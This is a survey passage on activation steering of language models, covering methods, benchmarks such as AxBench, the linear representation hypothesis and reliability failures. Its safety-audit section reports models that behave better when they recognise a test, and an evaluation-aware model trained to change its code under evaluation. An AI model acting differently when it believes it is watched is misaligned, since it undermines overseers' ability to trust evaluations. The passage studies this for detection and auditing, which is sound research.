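The first term is low when the steered model gives a high probability to example responses $y$ that contain the concept. The second term keeps $w$ inactive on most tokens, so the developer can also use the same vector to detect the concept. After training, the developer adds $\alpha w$ as with any other steering vector. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method in Wu and colleagues' tests that came close to matching prompting.

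The methods differ in what somebody has to supply:

| Method | Source of the change | Labelled examples | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM with a word list | Gradients at every token | None, only the list | None |
| PPLM with a classifier | Gradients at every token | Yes | Yes, of the classifier |
| ActAdd | One pair of prompts | Only the pair | None |
| CAA | Many paired prompts | Yes | None |
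| DiffMean | Two sets of texts | Yes | None |
| Autoencoder feature | One direction in the decoder | None, but somebody must choose the feature | Yes, of the autoencoder |
| Single neuron | The model's own weights | None, but somebody must choose the neuron | None |
| ReFT-r1 | Training on example responses | Yes | Yes, of the vector |

PPLM with a word list computes gradients but requires no training, because it uses them to change stored activations rather than any model's weights.

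### The assumption that concepts are directions

Adding the same vector to a model's hidden states for every text makes sense only if a concept corresponds to roughly the same direction in all of them, an assumption researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two claims that Anthropic's interpretability researchers associate with it. Under "composition as addition", a model represents informal feedback as the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality. Under "intensity as scaling", a text that only hints at Monday produces a shorter vector in the Monday direction than one that names the day.

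Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. Before large language models, researchers found that they could solve some word analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Linear probes can also detect many concepts in hidden states. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 7B Chat for answers that refused a request and answers that complied. The two kinds were mixed at layer 9 but formed separate groups at layer 10.

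The success of steering is also evidence that models represent a concept similarly across texts. If a model represented affection differently in every text, a vector computed from "Love" and "Hate" should not change unrelated sentences in a consistent way.

A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues found that linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering. A probe only has to separate two sets of examples, so it can rely on a difference that later layers barely use. Mean-difference vectors did better at steering, and researchers use them to detect concepts too. *Persona vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes directions for traits such as sycophancy and making things up. The company's researchers used these directions to control the traits, and to monitor them by measuring how far a model's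 hidden states had moved along each direction.

A single trait, such as risk-taking, can also correspond to more than one direction. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models as they answered questionnaires about risk and performed tasks that involved it. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported about themselves and what they did. A vector built from multiple-choice questions about a model's attitudes, as many CAA vectors are, may therefore change how the model describes itself more than how it behaves.

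Hewitt's own experiments challenge the hypothesis more directly. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on which of four strengths he used. He also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. At least for these vectors, the results contradict the claims that scaling a vector changes the intensity of a behaviour and that adding vectors combines their behaviours.

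Hewitt found vectors with these odd properties through gradient training, and vectors averaged over real texts might behave more simply. He argues that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He also accepts that some directions may be linear. His results show that the hypothesis fails for some directions, but not how often it fails for ordinary steering vectors. A developer therefore can't assume that halving a vector's tested strength will produce a milder version of the same effect.

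Turner and colleagues argue that steering might produce text that prompting cannot. Suppose a model has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It gives eloquent mathematics a low probability because its training data contained none, and perhaps no prompt would produce any. Adding a vector for eloquence while the model writes mathematics might produce some. This would work only if the two properties combine by addition, which a developer would have to check for each pair of properties.

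### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state contains only two numbers. Texts full of praise have an average hidden state of (3, 1), and texts without praise have an average of (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing that by its length of 2 gives the unit vector $v = (1, 0)$. The second number in $v$ is 0 because both averages have the same second number.

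The model is now writing a new text, and its hidden state is $h = (0.5, 2)$. It can choose between two tokens, "wonderful" and "and", whose logits are the first and second numbers. Without steering, the probability of "wonderful" is

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{2}} = 18\%.$$

At strength 2, the hidden state becomes (2.5, 2) and the probability rises to 62%. At strength 6, the state becomes (6.5, 2) and the probability rises to 99%.

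A text needs words like "and" as well as praise, so the model also has to stop writing "wonderful". Suppose that just after writing it, the model's hidden state is (−1, 2), which makes an immediate repeat unlikely:

| Hidden state before steering | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), in the middle of a sentence | 18% | 62% | 99% |
| (−1, 2), just after "wonderful" | 5% | 27% | 95% |

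At strength 2, steering favours praise, but the context still matters and the next word is usually "and". At strength 6, the context has almost no influence. If the hidden state before steering stays at (−1, 2), the model then has a 65% chance of following the first "wonderful" with nine more, compared with less than one in 100,000 at strength 2.

Strong steering can also weaken other information in the hidden state. Most current language models rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward step. If the model rescales (0.5, 2) to a length of 1, the second number becomes 0.97. If we first steer at strength 6, it becomes 0.29. In a real model, the part that shrinks might hold information about the user's question or the grammar of the sentence.

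In the example, the hidden state feeds straight into the logits, so adding $\alpha v$ raises the logit of "wonderful" by $\alpha$ in every context, just as a fixed decoding-time offset would. In practice, developers add the vector many layers before the output. The remaining layers can then make the same vector favor different words in different contexts, which is the main attraction of steering.

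### Choosing the layer, position and strength

A layer near the input may not have formed the concept yet, while a layer near the output leaves few steps in which the change can take effect. Researchers usually try many layers and keep the best. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer of two Llama 2 models with multipliers of −1 and 1, using 50 multiple-choice questions that they had not used to build the vector. The most effective layers in several studies were:

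| Model | Total layers | What the researchers steered | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 48 | Writing about weddings | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | Seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal | 13 and its neighbours |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | The same seven behaviours | Usually 14 or 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | Avoiding harmful text | 24 and 25 |

Middle layers are a common starting point for steering, but the best depth ranges from about an eighth of the way through GPT-2-XL to more than halfway through Gemma-2-9B. The concept being steered may explain part of this difference, since a topic with its own vocabulary could take fewer layers to represent than a behaviour such as refusal. Wang and colleagues found that steering reduced general ability more at the layers where it worked better.

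Latent steering requires choosing which token positions to read hidden states from when building the vector, and which positions to add the vector to. CAA reads them at the answer letter and adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so it is applied throughout the response. ActAdd adds its vector only near the start of the prompt, and the change affects later tokens through attention. Some newer methods vary the strength from token to token.

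Strengths are hard to compare between methods because their vectors have different lengths. In the two-dimensional example, a strength of 6 with the unit vector has the same effect as a strength of 3 with the original difference of (2, 0). Turner and colleagues usually searched strengths between 3 and 20 for ActAdd. Panickssery and colleagues used multipliers of 2 and −2 for their dessert example. They limited the range because larger multipliers made the text worse, according to human readers and GPT-4.

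Wu and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each concept. They tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, and an LLM judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether it contained the concept ($C$), whether it addressed the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

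which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever could get full marks for the concept and still score nothing. They picked the strength on five of the instructions and measured performance on the other five. Five is a small number, so the chosen strength may often not have been the best one.

Raising the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method tested. In the later layers, it also generally produced more of the concept, but in the earlier layers the concept became stronger and then weaker again. Desai and colleagues capped the size of the change to the hidden states to prevent such breakdowns.

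Trying many settings can make a useless vector look effective, since adding any large vector to the hidden states changes the output somehow. To guard against this, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before using any test results, and compares the vector with random ones of the same length. If a random vector changes the answers just as much, the effect does not come from the chosen vector's direction.

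### Steering in a safety audit

In 2026, Anthropic used steering to check whether its model Claude Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. Steering can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested without adding any text, whereas a prompt stating that the situation is real might itself suggest a test.

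The auditors used contrasting examples to compute vectors for three related concepts: awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and pretending to share the developers' aims. They then steered the model away from each concept, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card. The steered model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it and with harmful system prompts. Steering had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

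The increase in cooperation with misuse suggests that the model looked somewhat safer in ordinary tests than it was. But a vector for test awareness could also represent some general wariness, because texts about tests often mention suspicious requests. Removing that wariness would make the model more compliant even if it had never noticed it was being tested.

A smaller experiment avoids some of this uncertainty because its researchers knew how the model behaved outside tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering against test awareness made the model write code during evaluation as it did in normal use. The researchers had computed the steering vector from the original model, before training it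 to add type hints, so the vector could not simply have encoded that habit.

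## Where latent steering fails across inputs and domains

A steering vector that works well on average can still push many answers the wrong way, even when the new inputs closely resemble the examples used to build it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this input by input. The researchers built CAA vectors, which average the differences between paired answers, for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most of these datasets test for a trait or belief, such as the belief that no human is watching the model.

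For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the answer that shows the target behaviour, $y^+$, and the answer that does not, $y^-$:

$$m_\lambda = z(y^+) - z(y^-).$$

They repeated this at seven steering strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of that line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, it equals

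$$s = \frac{\sum_\lambda \lambda\, m_\lambda}{\sum_\lambda \lambda^2}.$$

With a slope of 2, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by $e^2$, or about 7. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour makes the model less likely to choose it.

### Answers that move the wrong way

In every dataset, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some of them, including almost half the questions in several datasets. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

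Part of the variation came from how the question presented its options. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", stood for the target behaviour, but this did not prevent the vector's effect from depending on which option did. Suppose the slope is 3 when the target answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". The average over a balanced dataset is 1, which suggests that steering works, even though it pushes the model away from the target behaviour on half the questions. The favoured option also differed between datasets, and in many of them most of the variation had no known cause.

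Tan and colleagues then tested whether a vector built under one prompt worked under another, for example one with an added line in the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average under the new prompt, particularly in Qwen.

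Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This relationship was weak, but it is a drawback because developers usually want steering for behaviour that a model does not already show. The shifts tested were also mild, since the instructions changed but the questions stayed the same. A developer who takes a vector from film reviews to a hospital pharmacy changes both the instructions and the questions.

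*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2024, summarised this and other disappointing results. Tan was one of its authors, so it is not an independent check on the study. It reports that many behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength, and that steering usually made models generally less capable. In one experiment it cites, steering sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used in the model's first stage of training would.

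The review gives more reason to expect transfer, since vectors that work on the kind of data they were made from tend to work on other kinds too. A developer could therefore test a vector with little effort in a few contexts before relying on it. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* offers some support, reporting that vectors trained on one example could affect whether a model refused requests or made up information across many inputs.

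### Predicting which vectors will work

Later research has made some of these failures easier to predict. Tan and colleagues had found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in Llama and Qwen, which suggested that the examples mattered more than the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the examples in 36 datasets using Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired hidden states pointed in similar directions.

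Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion weights and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and each trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the variances of all the numbers in the hidden states of one group. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average states with and without praise differed by (2, 0), so the top of the fraction is 4. If each number has a variance of 0.5 within each group, the bottom is 2 and the ratio is 2. If the variance is 5, the ratio is only 0.2, and the two groups overlap heavily.

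Across models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation. Part of the correlation may arise because a longer vector steers more strongly at the same multiplier. But the agreement between pairs, which does not depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well. A developer can compute either measure from the examples before testing the vector. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so neither shows that a high ratio predicts good results in open-ended writing.

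It is less clear how to choose better examples. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build a steering vector. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper on the same comparison, notes that all seven often produced the opposite of the intended effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found a larger difference in performance by also varying the point in the text where the researchers read the hidden states. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour. Text that already showed the behaviour did not necessarily give a good vector.

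The choice of model still matters for some methods. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, while the original studies had used only a handful of models. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. One of the methods was DoLA, which compares layers and also failed in Sun's truthfulness tests. The other two use different kinds of vector that carry a task. CAA was not tested, so the result does not apply directly to it.

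### From multiple choice to free writing

Multiple-choice tests can make steering look more effective than it is. They measure a shift between two logits even if it is too small to change the answer, and a model can pick the right letter even if it would ramble when writing a paragraph. Pres and colleagues (2024), cited in the Alignment Forum review, used stricter tests and found CAA less effective on several behaviours than earlier papers had reported. On the other hand, some of the reversals that Tan and colleagues found depended on the options "A" and "B", which do not appear in ordinary writing.

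Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian tested steering on summaries in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, formally published in 2026). They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights to summarize chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. For each property they wanted to control, they computed a vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They steered at strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 articles per setting, and scored the summaries with automatic measures.

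The table gives average scores for the Llama model with 1 billion weights on news articles. The prompt in the third column asked for the property directly, for instance by requesting simple language:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment (0 is neutral) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
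| Simple language (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as the prompt. At strength 2, it controlled topic and sentiment much better, but text quality began to fall at about that strength. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, summaries matched human-written references about equally well at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and steadily less well beyond that range. Text from smaller models degraded at lower strengths. In larger models, prompting and steering gave similar control, and prompting had almost no effect on quality at any model size.

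Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline as steering gets stronger. The model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with the vector. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment sometimes contained happy events that were not in the article. If a hospital steered summaries of patients' notes towards a reassuring tone, the summaries could therefore contain invented good news in fluent prose, which is harder to notice than nonsense. Steering for sentiment led to more invention than steering for readability, probably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what happened.

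Steering hardly increased toxicity at strengths below 2. Above that, the models tended to repeat toxic words in loops instead of writing toxic summaries. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which had taught the models to avoid toxic text. This is an extreme case of steering a model towards something it does not normally do.

One proposed reason for the loss of quality is that strong steering produces hidden states unlike any that occurred in training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related result, that a steered hidden state almost never matches one that any prompt could produce. But the theorem also applies to weak steering, which often does little harm, so how far the state has moved probably matters more than whether a prompt could have produced it.

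Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance between control and quality. In Gemma 3 12B, an encouraging or discouraging prompt with a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same effect. But when Braun and colleagues controlled topic with both methods at steering strengths above 1, quality fell further than with steering alone.

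One variant checked the hidden state before each token and skipped the steering if the state was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) proposes a related method that varies the steering strength with the context.

These results are more encouraging than the multiple-choice ones, partly because sentiment and readability are properties of a whole text. But at strength 1, the sentiment scores in the table varied by about 0.5 around their average of 0.20, so many summaries were still neutral or negative. All of these scores also came from automatic measures, which may have missed some of the subtler invented details.

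### Switching between English and Chinese

The language a model writes in should be easy to steer, because translations provide thousands of pairs that differ in little else and a program can check the result. Srivastav (2026, *Steering the Language Axis*) computed language directions from United Nations documents and tested them on a separate collection of texts, using seven models with about 1 to 27 billion weights. The directions transferred well. At one setting in Qwen 3.5-2B, steering produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector that changed the hidden states by the same amount.

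At the best settings, steering between Chinese and English worked almost perfectly in both directions. Finding those settings was harder, because the best layers differed between models and between directions. Srivastav ran each model at many layers and strengths and counted the outputs that were in the intended language without heavy repetition. Across these settings, 82.5% of Qwen 3.5-9B's outputs passed when steering from Chinese to English, but only 6.6% passed in the opposite direction. In Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 34.5% and 20.9%. English was the easier target in every model with a full comparison.

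Strong steering in the late layers made every model unstable in some way, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the network. In Qwen 3.5-2B, this range overlaps with layers 17 to 23 of 24, which were the best for producing Chinese. A developer who looked only at the share of Chinese characters could easily choose a setting that produces incoherent text.

Srivastav tested the cost on 200 school science questions, with Qwen 3.5-2B steered from English to Chinese:

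| Method | Reasoning in Chinese | Answers in a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate steering damaged the format of the answers more than the reasoning. Of the answers in a valid format, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering. The difference in correct answers between prompting and moderate steering could be due to chance. In a separate test, the prompt produced Chinese output 83% of the time, steering 90%, and the two together 95%.

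### Refusing when the documents are inadequate

Many assistants search a collection of documents and answer from what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant should decline if the documents lack the answer, and point out when they contradict one another. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models could tell these situations apart. They gave each model a question and five documents, with the names changed so that it could not answer from memory.

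The models' hidden states contained much of the information needed to sort cases into "answer", "refuse" and "conflict". A simple classifier that read one layer did this with up to 91% accuracy. Most models did little better than chance when prompted to sort the cases themselves, although the best prompt for gpt-oss-20b matched the classifier's 82% on that model.

Huq and colleagues computed one steering vector for refusing and another for reporting a conflict, and tried both at every layer on 80 examples. The gains varied by model. They were small in instruction-tuned Qwen and Granite models, which already followed the prompt fairly well, and steering the last layers made Granite much worse. Two models answered every question despite both the prompt and the vectors.

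The test had only 80 questions, and none had a good answer in its documents, so it could not show whether the vectors also made models refuse questions they should have answered. Such refusals could make steering not worth using for a pharmacy assistant.

### A test in medicine

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes errors on medical exam questions that steering may be unable to fix. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times, reasoning in writing before each answer. Liu focused on questions that the model got right at least six times out of ten, and called its wrong answers to them "overthinking". One might expect a small steering adjustment to correct these errors, because the model could usually answer the questions.

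A linear probe could partly detect overthinking from the hidden states, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and none meaningfully improved accuracy. Steering all answers along a direction shared by different kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Nine versions on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by less than one point either way.

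The software was probably not at fault, since the same set-up could steer refusals. Liu argues that the direction for overthinking overlaps too much with the directions the model uses to work out its answers. Alternatively, the signal may have been too weak to give a useful vector, since the probe did only slightly better than guessing. But a weak signal cannot explain the results of a clinical triage study that Liu also cites (Basu and colleagues, 2026), in which a probe detected hazards almost perfectly but four ways of intervening in the model could not use that information.

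Liu's vectors came from medical answers, so domain shift can't explain why they failed on medical questions. Steering also failed on science and mathematics questions, which suggests that the difficulty is in correcting reasoning, not just in medicine. Ten prompting methods, including asking the model to refine its own answer, also brought no clear improvement. Taking the most common of ten answers improved results by 7.4 points but takes ten times the computation.

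### Examples are also a specification

The contrasting examples used to build a vector specify what the developer wants, just as a prompt does, and they can leave out the same things. Suppose a pharmacy picks 100 of its staff's questions at random and builds a vector from a good and a bad answer to each. If one in 200 staff questions involves a feeding tube, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of them. If it contains one, that pair of answers contributes only a hundredth of the average that forms the vector.

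The pharmacy could collect more feeding-tube questions, but someone would first have to know that they matter. An underspecified prompt is missing the same knowledge. As with GeDi, a pharmacist can sort answers without being able to state the rule, but the sorting helps only with the kinds of questions the pharmacist sees.

Pairs of good and bad answers can also have several interpretations. If every good answer asks about the patient's kidneys and every bad answer gives a dose immediately, the difference between them might represent concern for kidney function, asking questions in general, or reluctance to name a dose. A written rule can state when it applies, as in "If the kidneys remove the medicine, ask about kidney function first." Steering with a fixed vector makes the same change whether the question is about gabapentin or a skin cream, so its effect can depend on the question only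 through how the later layers respond.

A low signal-to-noise ratio can show a developer that the examples disagree, but a high ratio does not mean that they represent the right thing. Length alone might separate the good answers from the bad ones, which could also mislead GeDi's guide. The vector could then score well on test questions from the same collection without making the answers safer for patients. To catch this, a pharmacist would have to read steered answers to questions from outside that collection, including some that need no warning.

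## Prompts and latent steering compared on the same tasks

A developer choosing between a prompt and a steering vector needs to compare them on the same task with the same judge. AxBench, the 2025 benchmark that introduced ReFT-r1, made that comparison for hundreds of concepts and found that prompting performed better. Newer methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench, though usually with some drawback that the score doesn't measure.

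### The AxBench results

Each AxBench task asks a model to answer an ordinary instruction while including an unrelated concept, such as terms related to apple trees. The concepts came from short descriptions that language models had written for autoencoder features. The tests used Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models from 2024, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The steering methods acted at one of two depths in each model, giving four settings with 500 concepts each.

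The steering methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, a second language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description alone, sometimes adding examples of its own.

Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of an LLM judge's ratings, from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance and fluency. An answer that is relevant and fluent but only hints at the concept gets ratings of 1, 2 and 2, and scores

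$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}} = 1.5.$$

If the concept is missing altogether, the score is 0, although the ordinary average of 0, 2 and 2 would be 1.33.

The average scores in the table are based on the benchmark's public results page (Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*) and on a later paper's copy of the LoReFT results. LoReFT trains small matrices that edit the hidden states of the input at four layers.

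| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | All four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

LoReFT matched the prompts on the smaller model. On the larger one, the prompts led by 0.30 because their score rose by half while the steering methods gained little or nothing. A larger model follows instructions better, which directly helps a prompt but not a fixed vector.

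The prompts scored well below the maximum. An average score of 0.9 out of 2 could mean that 45% of the answers scored 2 and the rest scored 0, or that nearly all scored about 1.

The methods ranked very differently when they only had to detect a concept. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, difference of means scored 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and a prompt 0.929. The same probe's steering score was only 0.098.

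### What the benchmark favours

AxBench defines each concept with a phrase. The model that writes the prompt and the judge that decides whether the concept is present both receive this phrase, as did the language model that generated the steering methods' training examples. A prompt gives the phrase directly to the model being tested, whereas a steering vector has to be learned from the examples, so it would be surprising if the vector performed better.

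The task also suits prompting because an instruction-tuned model can comply by adding a sentence about apple trees to an answer about tax. AxBench instructs the prompt-writing model to have answers mention the concept even if it seems out of context, and instructs the concept judge to disregard coherence. Few developers want such additions, and they more often want a change that depends on the case, such as a warning that appears only when a patient needs it.

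One part of the design favors steering, because steering uses the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while prompting gets one attempt. Trying 14 prompts per concept and keeping the best would probably have raised the prompting score too.

The judge is adequate for comparing averages but unreliable on single answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AxBench's team checked the judge against five people, who each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.58), about as well as the people's ratings correlated with one another (0.57).

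AxBench has no tasks where the target is hard to put into words, so its results neither support nor rule out steering in domains where this is the case. In every AxBench task, the prompt had the advantage of a phrase describing the target. If pharmacists, for example, can sort answers but cannot write down the rule they use, no such phrase exists. A fair test would give both methods the same sorted answers. The prompt could contain some of them as worked examples, or an automatic search could look for an instruction that reproduces the pharmacists' choices. Steering would build its vector from the same answers, and other pharmacists would judge the results of both methods.

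### Better-chosen autoencoder features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) disputed the low score for autoencoder features. They suspected that the features' descriptions were more at fault than the features themselves. AxBench had taken the features and their machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature produces something other than the described concept, and the judge gives the output zero for that concept.

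They therefore labelled features using text that people had already tagged. Their source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts, for example with "baseball". The procedure had four steps:

1. Run posts from one forum through Gemma-2 9B and its autoencoder, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Treat each feature as a detector that fires when this share passes a threshold, and measure how well it predicts each tag.
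3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

They repeated this for 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and steered with the chosen features at two layers. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning baseline. Prompts for the same tags still scored higher overall than the features. They also scored higher than AxBench's prompts, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia description. On the concept rating alone, the gap between features and prompts nearly closed. Most of the prompts' overall lead must therefore come from relevance and fluency, which fits the researchers' description of feature steering as a kind of "controlled damage".

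This shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen autoencoder features can do. The public leaderboard supports this. On Gemma-2 9B, a version that filters out unsuitable features averages 0.51, three times the score of the unfiltered version.

But the new test is easier in one respect, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags for which the autoencoder had a well-matched feature. A developer starts with a requirement, and there may be no feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled text, although the main attraction of autoencoders was that they didn't need labels.

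They suggest that tuning the strength for each feature also helped, because they understood AxBench to have used one strength for all concepts. But AxBench chose a strength for each concept, so the tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Some of AxBench's zeros may be the judge's mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found several steered answers that the judge had scored 0 for the concept even though they were about the right topic or one very close to it. In a small trial, Danish students rated some qualities more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

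### Training a vector on pairs of answers

Some of the AxBench researchers tried to improve the steering vectors instead. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training objective is a poor fit because it raises the probability of example answers that contain the concept but does nothing to lower the probability of answers that don't. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains on both kinds of answer.

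For an instruction $x$, let $y^c$ be an answer with the concept and $y$ one without it. With the steering vector added, training increases

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y^c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by length stops longer answers from counting for more. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is large when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the other one, and is never below 1. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable, for example, so training pushes harder on it.

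A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, covers suppression. Here the program removes from each hidden state $h$ whatever part points along the vector $w$,

$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and training favours the answer without the concept. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. One vector therefore learns to add the concept and to take it away.

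An earlier method, BiPO, also trained on pairs of answers but penalised the steered model for moving away from the original. Its vectors scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma-2 models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents the unlikely answers that AxBench requires, so RePS drops it.

The table compares single vectors with prompting, averaging the two settings for each Gemma-2 model:

| Model | Prompt | Vector, usual training | Vector, RePS |
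|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.55 | 1.23 | 1.27 |

RePS improved on the usual training at every model size, but by very little on the Gemma-3 models. It beat the prompts in one of the two settings on the smallest model, but fell well short of them on the other three models. The Gemma-3 scores are not comparable with the Gemma-2 scores because the Gemma-3 tests used 100 concepts, adjusted data and answers up to six times as long.

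More complicated edits did not scale better. LoReFT was the best alternative to prompting in AxBench's original results, but with RePS training it scored 0.65 on Gemma-3 12B and 0.44 on the 27B model, far below the scores of a single vector. Wu and colleagues say a more thorough search of the training settings might have helped.

They also tested suppression, using requests rewritten to draw out the concept. They reversed the judge's concept rating, so 2 meant the concept was absent. On Gemma-2, the RePS vectors scored within about 0.05 of vectors trained the usual way, and on Gemma-3 they scored 0.12 and 0.09 higher. An instruction to avoid the concept beat both kinds of vector in every setting, scoring at least 1.26, while no vector scored above 1.21. But the vectors were harder for users to override than written instructions.

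### The best scores of late 2026

HyperSteer is the method ranked above prompting on the public leaderboard. It trains a separate network that converts a written description of a concept into a steering vector. Its listed average is 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting, but it has results for only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead is about 0.01. Like prompting, HyperSteer needs a written description, so it is no easier to use when the requirement is hard to describe.

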